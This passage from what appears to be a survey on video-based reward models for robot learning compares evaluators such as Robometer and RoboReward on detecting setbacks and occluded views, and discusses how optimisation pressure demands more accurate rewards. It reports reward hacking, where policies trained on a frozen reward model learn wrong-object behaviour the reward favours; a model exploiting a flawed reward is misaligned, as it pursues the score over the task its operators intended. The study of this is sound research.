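None of the evaluators detected lost progress reliably. Robometer missed about three quarters of the drops in progress, and more than four in five of the drops it predicted didn't happen. This is consistent with its F1 of 0.81 for failure detection, because a monitor can use the whole attempt to decide whether the attempt failed, while the benchmark requires a correct judgement every second.

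Detection also depended on the kind of setback. Robometer detected more than half of the cases where the robot lost a condition it had already achieved. Wrong placements were harder to detect, because a robot that puts a cup down smoothly on the wrong shelf appears to be making progress. General-purpose models predicted a drop in progress after such errors hardly more often than they did overall.

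Overall accuracy can hide all this. About 90% of changes in the correct score are increases, so a program that always predicts an increase is right about 90% of the time. Even on a measure that weights increases and decreases equally, that program scores about 0.47, higher than half of the specialised reward models that use one camera.

#### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Another weakness of video-based rewards is that the robot's own arm may block the camera's view. The team labelled whether each camera showed enough to judge the task, then compared evaluators on good and poor views of the same attempts. Nearly all did worse with the poor view. Robometer's score on the balanced measure fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

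None of the evaluators could flag insufficient evidence. When the video didn't show the task, most of the models that compared two frames at a time still predicted progress. A low score can therefore mean that the robot failed or that the camera didn't capture the attempt, and a high score may have no basis in the video.

More cameras help if the model has separate inputs for them. All five models the team tested with such inputs did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good view alone. This matters when changing robots because a new body may hide different parts of the scene. Developers should check what the cameras show before blaming the reward model for a loss of accuracy.

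### How optimisation raises the accuracy a reward needs

Liang and colleagues conclude from their survey that a reward needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised. By this reasoning, a reward used to choose among finished attempts can be less accurate than one used for RL.

The regret bound for best-of-N supports this, since its error term is proportional to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. If N rises from 4 to 64, $\varepsilon$ must be four times smaller to keep that term the same. RL can change the policy far more than best-of-N does at N = 64.

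RoboReward's results fit the claim too. The model was good at identifying successful attempts, but using it in online RL led to fewer successes than using Robometer, partly because it gave top grades to attempts with the wrong object. CriticHack also supports the claim, since training on a frozen Robometer increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

Robometer's own results qualify the claim. A model that misses three quarters of setbacks still raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable, but RL evidently doesn't always need precise second-by-second scores. Random errors partly cancel over many attempts. The harmful errors consistently favour a wrong behaviour that the policy can learn, and average accuracy doesn't separate them from the rest.

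How accurate a reward must be depends on more than optimisation pressure. A failure monitor puts no such pressure on its reward if the policy never trains on the alarms, but it still has to detect failures in time, and a missed spill may do more harm than a poorly chosen training clip. Filtering can also require an accurate reward, because keeping the best 100 clips from a huge archive selects much more strongly than keeping the best tenth.

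No experiment in the survey varies the pressure while keeping the reward the same, so the survey's conclusion is inferred from several kinds of evidence rather than measured directly. Lee and colleagues used RL to train policies in simulation on increasingly accurate versions of a reward model, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward's accuracy and the policy's success. This shows that accuracy matters in training, but it doesn't show that training needs a more accurate reward than reranking does.

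A simple, direct test of the claim would be to freeze a reward model, use it for reranking with increasing N and for RL runs of increasing length, and record true successes and each kind of failure on a familiar and an unfamiliar robot. This would also show whether a new body makes the reward easier to exploit, which scores on recorded videos can't show.
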